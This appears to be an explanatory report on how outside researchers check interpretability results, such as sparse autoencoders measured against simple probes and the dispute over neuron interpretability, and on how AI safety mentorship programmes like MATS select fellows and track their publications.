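Outside researchers can also start with a finding about a closed model and look for it in open ones. Anthropic added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

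Lederman and Mahowald (2026), at the University of Texas at Austin, repeated the experiment on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. These models also detected that something had changed, but they often named the wrong concept, typically a common, concrete word such as "apple". The researchers concluded that a model can detect a disturbance without access to its content. They could not test whether Claude does the same.

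Basic forms of this ability do not require a very large model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models, and all those with more than 1 billion weights did better than chance. Accuracy generally rose with model size, though not with every increase.

More detailed findings may still depend on the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) detected signs of introspection in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and in two larger models. In the Qwen model, two measures of the effect were correlated across prompts (r = 0.68), which might have been a clue to how it works. In the larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

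## Replications and baseline tests of published methods

Checking published results suits researchers outside frontier labs, mainly because it takes little compute. The original team has often released the parts of the experiment that took the most compute to produce. For example, anyone can download Gemma 2 and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind trained for it, and testing the SAEs takes little more than running the model and fitting small classifiers. Outside researchers also have less reason to defend a method that a lab has promoted.

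Researchers get credit mostly for new results, and it is hard to measure how much checking of earlier work this prevents. One hint is that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, knew of only two papers in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had failed to help with a practical task, despite the large literature on SAEs. One found SAE features worse than neurons at separating geographic information. The other found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons. Perhaps few people had run such tests, or they had run them and not written them up.

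Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) indirectly. They compare the SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, or check whether the results change when they should and not otherwise.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and Max Tegmark worked at MIT, and their co-authors Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, so the project was lab-mentored. Its main tests used Gemma Scope, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to make.

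An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation vector. The team's SAE probe uses only k features, usually 16 or 128. To choose them, the team calculated how much each feature's average differs between the two classes of text in the training data:

d_i = |mean(z_i for positive texts) − mean(z_i for negative texts)|

Here z_i is the coefficient of feature i. The k features with the largest d_i are the inputs to a logistic regression, a standard classifier based on a weighted sum. The team expected this to help most when training data was scarce or unreliable. If the SAE already has a feature for basketball, for instance, a few examples should be enough to find it.

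The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or an athlete plays basketball. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

With many SAEs and many values of k to try, some SAE probe will often beat the ordinary probes by luck. To guard against this, the team imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five ordinary methods, who picks the one that does best on validation data (examples set aside for that choice) and then uses it on separate test data. The team then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, the larger quiver should give better test results.

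With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the team varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
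| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average improvement |
| Different test texts | Another language, altered names or other changes, in 8 datasets | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

For the last two rows, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations. They also repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with another group's SAEs.

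Another advantage of SAE probes is that people can read what their features respond to. In one task, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. A language model ranked the probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, putting mentions of living rooms first and objects related to scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on the test sentences by 0.024, so the descriptions helped a little.

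The team also found SAEs promising for spotting misleading patterns and wrong labels in datasets, and for detecting properties spread over several tokens. But in each case they later got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs. If they had not tried those methods, they could have published several positive results.

### Steering and concept detection in AxBench

At Stanford, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested whether SAEs could both detect concepts in a model and control it. Their benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each should already have an SAE feature.

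For each concept, the team made 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, at less than $0.00006 each. The concept detection test also included difficult negative examples, which used a related word with a different meaning. For a concept about rivers, such an example might mention a bank that lends money.

To test steering, the team changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

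S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero. This matters because strong steering often makes a model talk about a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, without answering the question.

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every other steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The best detection methods included difference-in-means, the subtraction of average activations that Soligo's team used to find a direction for emergent misalignment. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

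The Stanford team also tested its own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and was competitive on both tests. The team's interest in promoting ReFT-r1 can hardly explain the result, because methods it had not invented also beat SAEs.

A fairer objection is that the comparison gave the other methods labelled examples, while the SAEs relied on automatic descriptions of their features. If a description was wrong, the SAE scored low even if another of its features matched the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this at the Technical University of Denmark in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. They call their work a partial rebuttal.

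This result suggests that SAEs contain useful directions and that much of the problem was in finding them. It also removes one reason for using an SAE, which is that it needs no labels. If a researcher can name a concept in advance, a language model can write enough labelled examples for less than a cent, and the researcher can calculate a direction from them without training an SAE.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

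Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about its own SAEs, and in March 2025 it published a forum post on their negative results in practical tasks. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data, ordinary linear probes did better than probes built from SAE features. The team made SAE research a lower priority, which was one step in the change of strategy that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes.

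DeepMind's post is not fully independent of Kantamneni's study, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who worked on the study, belonged to the DeepMind team. AxBench provides more independent support, although it too used Gemma Scope. DeepMind's post also shows that researchers inside a lab sometimes criticise its methods, in this case less than a year after the team had used a great deal of computing power on Gemma Scope. The negative results did not obviously harm the people who reported them. Engels, for example, was a co-author of the DeepMind team's strategy post by December 2025.

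All three studies tested concepts the researchers had chosen beforehand. SAEs may be more useful when researchers do not know what to look for. OpenAI's team, for example, found its "toxic persona" feature by searching. To use a probe, someone would have had to suspect such a feature first and collect examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite successes, including Marks and colleagues' use of SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. They point out that each of these successful studies looked at a single example, and that some compared SAEs with better baselines than others. They do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

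### Untrained networks and different random seeds

Other studies test whether SAE features reveal what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing about language, yet automatic scoring rated their SAE features about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers.

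SAEs may find interpretable features in random networks because these networks preserve differences in the input. Even a random network turns "cat" into a different vector from "dog", so an SAE can find a direction that responds to "cat". A language model will describe this feature easily and predict its activity well, though the network did no useful computation. Zhang and Bowman had found the same problem with probes years earlier.

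A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a feature. SAE features from trained models may still be meaningful, and researchers can test them with interventions, as Cunningham's and OpenAI's teams did.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs learn the same features each time they are trained. They trained SAEs on the same model and texts, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar inconsistency in three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

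SAEs that penalise large coefficients were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the largest ones, even when the same number of features were active. OpenAI used the fixed-number design to avoid shrinking the coefficients, but this may have made the SAEs less consistent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

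Later work explains part of the disagreement between seeds. Suppose a model represents something by a position in a plane, as the modular addition network does with its circles. An SAE with non-negative coefficients can describe every point in the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, but directions at 60°, 180° and 300° work equally well. The closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so comparing single features would show no good match even though both SAEs span the same plane.

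Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, showed that this can happen in artificial data with known features. They also estimated how likely each feature in real SAEs was to have a similar counterpart after training with another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

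The 30% figure therefore understates how reliably SAEs find the features that matter most. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can perform well overall without learning reproducible features. Someone who builds an argument on one feature can train a second SAE with another seed and check whether the feature reappears, which takes much less compute than training the language model.

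### The dispute over whether neurons are understandable

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread this evidence. If he is right, outside researchers could study the neurons in any open-weight model without training an SAE or waiting for a lab to release one.

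Cammarata worked with Chris Olah at OpenAI on InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best-known examples of polysemanticity. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. When he first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in versions he trained with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data.

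His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. About 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by comparison, an OpenAI project he started rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable.

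He explains many apparently mixed neurons with what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether this is one job or three is a matter of judgement, so two people could get very different percentages from the same neurons.

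The essay received both great praise and sharp criticism. Newsroom America summarised the reactions that MIT Technology Review had collected in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. He nonetheless defends interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, partly on the grounds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

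Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

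Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible, because a person might be able to describe most neurons individually and still not know how they work together to produce an answer.

### Tests of the neuron claim

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's expert neuron activations to zero for each token raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that was far more important than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activated a neuron from random text.

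Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "boats" would pass this test even if the neuron responded only to one particular ship. AxBench's difficult negative examples would reveal this sort of error. In one of the team's harder tests, a model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated activations back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

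Within three weeks, a group writing as inneratom-ai had checked the first result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

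These figures partly support Hilton's objection. Even if every neuron were easy to describe, an explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them. inneratom-ai also found that the original 7.8% left out neurons in a part of the model that is always active. When the group included them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when the group ranked all the neurons together. The group plans to test the 90% claim but has not yet done so.

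Another forum author, testingthewaters (2026), questioned the researchers' choice of texts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and wants the method tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual situations, where neurons that behave predictably on ordinary text may not do so.

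Support came from Anthropic on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

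Jasmine Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellows programme, so it is another lab-mentored project. Its finding is also narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test without having a single main function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with trained methods. Neurons steered models about as well as the trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also performed worse than this kind of classifier in 2025.

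Goodfire is not a frontier lab, but it still has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Peer review and forum review

The exchange about neurons took place on company websites, in the press and on LessWrong within about six weeks, whereas formal peer review usually takes months. Forum readers can also improve work directly, as two commenters did with the logit lens in 2020.

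Nobody is obliged to review a forum post. The posts by inneratom-ai and testingthewaters both asked for responses, and neither had received a comment by early December. Conference organisers assign reviewers, so even an unknown author gets a few readers. Those reviewers may also know older literature that regular forum readers have missed, such as the language research whose methods newcomers are said to have reinvented.

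Reviewers rarely rerun experiments. A matrix-based account of how networks combine card shuffles passed peer review at ICML in 2023, and Stander's team later disputed it. Reviewers are better at catching a missing baseline or an overstated conclusion than at catching a wrong explanation that fits all the reported data.

Readers discussed this trade-off in the comments on an article by Celia Ford in Transformer, an AI news site, about how AI safety researchers have built institutions apart from academia. One commenter, who runs an AI safety programme, thought the community valued fast progress too highly and spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. Another said that most MATS fellows do publish at major conferences. A third considered academic review slow and largely useless. The commenters were self-selected and were discussing AI safety in general, but their comments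 show that researchers inside the community share some of the academics' worries.

Short projects are especially prone to the errors described in this section. In a weekend, a team can find an SAE feature with a convincing description, but has little time to train another SAE, repeat the analysis on a random network or try a simpler method. A hackathon team that got the promising early results of Kantamneni's team shortly before the deadline would probably have submitted them without further tests.

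Studies of famous methods cannot show how often interpretability results fail replication or baseline tests. Researchers tested SAEs because many people used them, and most student projects attract no such attention. To estimate an error rate, auditors would have to rerun the main experiment from each project in a random sample that included hackathon entries and reports that never reached a conference. They would also need to record the projects they could not rerun because the code or data was missing. Otherwise the sample would favour the teams that had documented their work most carefully.

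## Mentorship programmes: applications, project lists and alumni surveys

Some of the papers described above came out of mentorship programmes, including Chughtai's on card shuffles and Shone's on neurons. It is fairly easy to find out how these programmes choose people, but much harder to tell how much they affect what those people later publish. Most of the available figures cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work, and only a few cover interpretability specifically.

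### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS ran its tenth cohort in summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned evaluation based on the programme's own records, counts 2,203 applicants for places in the cohort and about 120 offers, so roughly one applicant in 18 was offered one. The seventh cohort, in winter 2024–25, had only 878 applicants, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

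The selection had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly did not meet a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and about 600 people advanced.
3. Applicants chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors, and each stream ranked its candidates. About 120 people got offers and about 63 went on a waiting list.

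For the empirical track, which includes most interpretability streams, the score in the second stage was

score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

T = 0.50 × (machine learning engineering) + 0.30 × (software engineering) + 0.20 × (mathematics).

Here R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with 80 out of 100 for research, 71 for technical skills and 60 for soft skills would get a final score of 73.9 with directly relevant experience but 57.9 with experience from a distant field, so a good physicist new to AI would be at a large disadvantage.

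Mathematics counts for only 7% of the total score (0.35 × 0.20). Yet MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and relevant research skills when ranking candidates, while streams on controlling AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Using one score for everyone may have screened out some people whom interpretability mentors would have wanted.

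Neel Nanda, who leads the best-known interpretability stream, runs his own admissions. In a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he said the process relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews. In 2026, of 14 of his trainees who had failed MATS's second stage, 8 were still ranked by at least one stream, mostly through this separate route. The sample is small and Nanda already knew their work, but the general score would have excluded all of them.

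Among applicants to the empirical track, the score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whom the streams would rank. This figure is partly circular, because people with low scores rarely reached the stage at which mentors could rank them. Among applicants who reached that stage, the AUC was 0.68. Many streams also offered a test of research judgement, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. About 394 people took it, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, and it predicted the rankings about as well as the score did.

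It is harder to predict who will do well once admitted. In three earlier cohorts, results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The evaluation summarises this as "at most ~25%", which the 34% figure contradicts. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, so the application data may still separate strong candidates from weak ones, even though it is a poor guide to differences among the strong ones.

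### From the first week to a paper

The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stalled projects.

Each stream chooses projects in its own way. In the largest, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations present ideas at the start, and fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind talks through ideas with his fellows and then meets them as a group for an hour a week. His stream tests interpretability methods against simpler baselines, the kind of work that exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, now also accepts projects that do not look inside the model, if simpler methods suit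 the problem. Papers by Conmy's and Nanda's fellows are lab-mentored projects for as long as the two mentors work at a frontier lab.

Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. The decision depends on the mentor's support and a blind review of the earlier work. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS (2026) estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. A fellow who takes the full extension may therefore have worked on a paper for more than a year, rather than just the initial 12 weeks.

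### How the other programmes differ

The table compares six programmes. The terms for MATS, LASR Labs and ARENA come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November. Those for SPAR and AI Safety Camp come from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for applicants. For the Anthropic Fellows Program, the table gives the length at launch, taken from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

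| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional extension | Berkeley or London | $1,250 a week | Research under a mentor |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000 | Take a team project through to publication |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 6 months at launch | On site | Paid | Safety research under Anthropic mentors |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | London | Travel, housing and meals | Technical training |
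| SPAR | About 3 months, part-time | Online | None | A first research result |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, part-time | Online | None | A first research result |

ARENA is a course, so its participants are not expected to produce a paper. It teaches how transformers work and how to do mechanistic interpretability, with programming exercises that anyone can download. According to the roadmap, many mentors elsewhere assume their fellows know this material. Pivotal is a research fellowship aimed at people who could go straight into a job afterwards.

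SPAR and AI Safety Camp suit people who cannot leave a job or degree. SPAR is also easier to get into. The roadmap estimates that someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects in autumn 2025 had about a 20% chance of a place, compared with about 5% at MATS in summer 2026. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, which is under 1.6%.

Hackathons can also lead to fellowships. Apart Research, which runs weekend hackathons, selects 5% to 20% of submissions for a follow-up of four to six weeks, and about 40% of participants in the follow-up continue to a fellowship of several months. At these rates, about 2% to 8% of submissions lead to a fellowship.

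The programmes in the table are free to join. Algoverse, which offers a free AI safety fellowship, also runs a research programme that charges tuition. Readers of the roadmap criticised the paid programme for turning a route to publication into a business. Algoverse's founder replied that the fees pay for mentoring and computing power, and that many of the programme's students have no realistic access to a university lab.

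The roadmap recommends training first, then a part-time programme, then a full-time one. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* suggests that most people skip some of these steps. It examined 647 profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, of people from nine fellowships, and only 12.4% listed an earlier fellowship. The figure for MATS was 33 of 218, or 15.1%. The true percentages are probably higher, because people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. The data also covers only an estimated third to half of all alumni.

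### The share of projects about interpretability

SPAR's public lists show what mentors want newcomers to work on. In spring 2026, SPAR offered 137 projects and labelled each with one or more topics. The labels for interpretability were "mechanistic interpretability" and "developmental interpretability", the study of how a network's internals change during training. No project had both labels. The share of projects that count as interpretability depends on how strictly one follows the labels.

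| What counts as interpretability | Projects | Share of all 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | 19 | 14% |
| Projects with either label | 25 | 18% |
| The same, without two projects on numerical methods | 23 | 17% |
| Those 23 plus four unlabelled projects that use a model's internals | 27 | 20% |

The two projects on numerical methods are about rounding a model's weights and about why the same input can give slightly different results on different computers. Neither aims to explain how a model works. By contrast, SPAR filed a project on interpreting models that reason without words only under "chain of thought", the term for a model's written reasoning. A project on how AI agents behave when left alone has the mechanistic label, although its description covers only behaviour.

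About a fifth is a substantial share for a list that also includes more than a dozen biosecurity projects and many on law and international politics. Some projects continue work described earlier. Georg Lange proposed building AI agents that read attribution graphs and explain the circuits in them, after an earlier SPAR team had built agents that explain single features. Xavier Poncini of the research organisation Simplex wanted to know whether a structure found in toy transformers also appears in large language models given a suitable prompt.

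No mentor on the 25 labelled projects lists a frontier lab as an employer, though one was a fellow at Anthropic. The mentors are mostly academics, independent researchers and staff of small organisations. They include Mario Giulianelli, whose team won the best-paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and Aaron Mueller, one of the workshop's current organisers. SPAR therefore lets newcomers enter interpretability without relying on a frontier lab for supervision, and puts them in contact with the older academic community.

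*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) covers more programmes. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and assigned research themes to each, instead of using the programmes' own labels. This makes the categories more consistent, but borderline cases depend on one person's judgement.

These counts measure what programmes offer, not how many people work on it. Each MATS stream or SPAR project counts once, even if the stream takes several fellows or the project is cancelled for lack of applicants. An older figure for MATS covers completed work. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, according to the programme's retrospective on that cohort. This is much more than SPAR's share in 2026, but it does not show that interest has fallen, because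 the programmes differ and a presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about it.

### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The survey used a broad definition of publication, and the most common kind was a LessWrong post (45%).

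People who have published may be more willing to answer a survey about their careers. The possible effect of this is large, because more than half of the alumni did not reply. If none of them had published, the rate for all alumni would be

0.46 × 0.68 ≈ 31%.

If all of them had, it would be

0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 ≈ 85%.

Both extremes are unlikely. If non-respondents had published half as often as respondents, the overall rate would be about 50%.

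MATS also asked whether the publications would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must be a share of a smaller group, presumably those with a publication. If so, about 53% of all respondents had a publication that they thought might not exist without MATS.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because it combines two very different answers. Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance of not publishing could reasonably choose "possibly". Other answers suggest smaller effects. 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

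Some fellows might have done similar research anyway. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned it with one, and 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment. They could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap.

The 2024 survey is more informative about which parts of the programme people valued. Of those surveyed, 82% said their peers provided a significant part of the value or more, 72% said the same about mentorship, and 63% had met someone to do research with. According to MATS, the less helpful mentors were generally those with little time or little experience of mentoring.

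A few alumni described downsides. One said that writing a research proposal and preparing a short talk had taken a lot of time away from research. Another said they might have become a better engineer by staying in an industry job, and a third came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community. People who had a bad time may be less likely to fill in the survey.

### The 2025 survey and the publication tracker

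MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses from its first eight cohorts. The results appear in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same unsigned evaluation as the selection figures. MATS or somebody working for it almost certainly produced the evaluation, because it uses anonymised copies of MATS's application records and recommends changes to the next round. Remarks about software bugs and a "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the analysis.

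Its text and tables disagree. According to the text, alumni named direct skill development less often than connections and a stronger CV, but in the table skills have the most mentions (32), followed by the CV (30) and connections (24). The text puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the table gives 83% to 100%. For one group, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which is possible only if many people are counted in both categories. These employment figures are not safe to use until someone checks them against the original answers.

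The publication figures look more plausible. The table covers 106 respondents, and its percentages imply that 68 of them (64%) had published at least once and 35 (33%) had a paper at a leading conference. The 64% is close to the 2024 figure of 68%, but people again chose whether to reply.

A second source, MATS's list of its fellows' publications, avoids that problem. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the results for each cohort. It lists 96 people for the eighth cohort, close to the 98 fellows who took part that summer, so hardly anyone is missing. The next table adds up the figures for people who left after the main programme and people who stayed longer.

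| Cohort | Published, according to the 2025 survey | Published, according to the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 10 of 10 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

The survey's publication rate was far too high for the fifth cohort, from which only ten people replied, but close to the tracker's for the sixth and seventh. The eighth cohort had barely finished when MATS sent the survey, which probably explains why its rate was so much higher in the tracker several months later. The sources may also define a publication differently. Still, the tracker makes it likely that most fellows in recent cohorts eventually publish something. The range of 31% to 85% for the earliest cohorts supports only a much weaker conclusion.

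Neither source separates interpretability from other topics, so they don't show whether interpretability fellows publish more or less than other fellows. Both also give numbers of people rather than papers. In January 2026, MATS credited its more than 500 fellows with just over 160 papers, and several fellows often co-author the same paper.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

A high publication rate in a survey of fellows does not by itself show that a programme helps, because the survey doesn't measure how many would have published without it. Suppose that 70% of fellows publish. If 60% of all fellows would have published anyway, the programme made the difference for about 10 in every 100, compared with about 50 if only 20% would have.

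The first possibility is realistic because full-time programmes choose people who are already productive. The roadmap estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that those accepted typically have a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or the equivalent. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, but its reviewers score applicants' publication records, and these scores help predict who will publish later.

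In the tracker, 75% of fellows in cohorts five to eight who apparently stayed for the extension have published, compared with 59% of those who left after the main programme. The extension's extra time and support should help fellows publish, but mentors also decide whom to endorse for it, and they are likely to favour fellows whose projects are going well. The 16-point gap combines both effects, which cannot be separated using the tracker's data.

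Measuring a programme's effect requires knowing what happened to similar people who did not get in. Neither MATS survey includes rejected applicants. The selection evaluation compares accepted and rejected applicants only to find out which ones mentors preferred, and does not compare what they published later. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* calls this question the "Golden Egg" and reports that the leaders of several fellowships want an answer. Its author had not found a way to get one and asked readers for ideas.

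MATS already has much of what such a study would need. Mentors ranked both the people who got offers in 2026 and the roughly 63 on the waiting list. Candidates just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, particularly since applications are a poor way to distinguish between strong candidates. Researchers could look up both groups' publications two years later, without needing survey responses. They would have to exclude people who later got a place from the waiting list, or treat them separately. A stronger design would choose between closely matched candidates at random.

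With one cohort, a study could detect only a large effect. If 70% of 60 accepted people and 50% of 60 rejected people published, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 17 points. Four cohorts of that size would reduce it to about 9 points. A study of interpretability alone would have far fewer people to compare. With 12 in each group, the margin would be about 38 points, so the study would have to combine many cohorts or several programmes.

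Of the 647 profiles, 139 listed more than one fellowship, and some applicants rejected by MATS presumably join LASR Labs or SPAR instead. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option. That would help applicants choose between programmes, but it would underestimate what mentorship programmes achieve together.

An average can also miss the results that matter most. After the summer 2023 cohort, a member of the MATS team thought it plausible that the best one to five fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, where Lee Sharkey supervised early work on sparse autoencoders, would not exist without MATS. A comparison of publication rates would give helping to create such an organisation no more weight than a single forum post.

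## What experienced researchers advise outsiders to study

Newcomers without a mentor often choose their first problems by following published advice. This advice deserves some weight because the researchers who write it have watched many projects succeed and fail. But their employers, their need to recruit fellows and their favourite methods may also influence what they recommend, and they seldom offer evidence that people who take their advice do better research.

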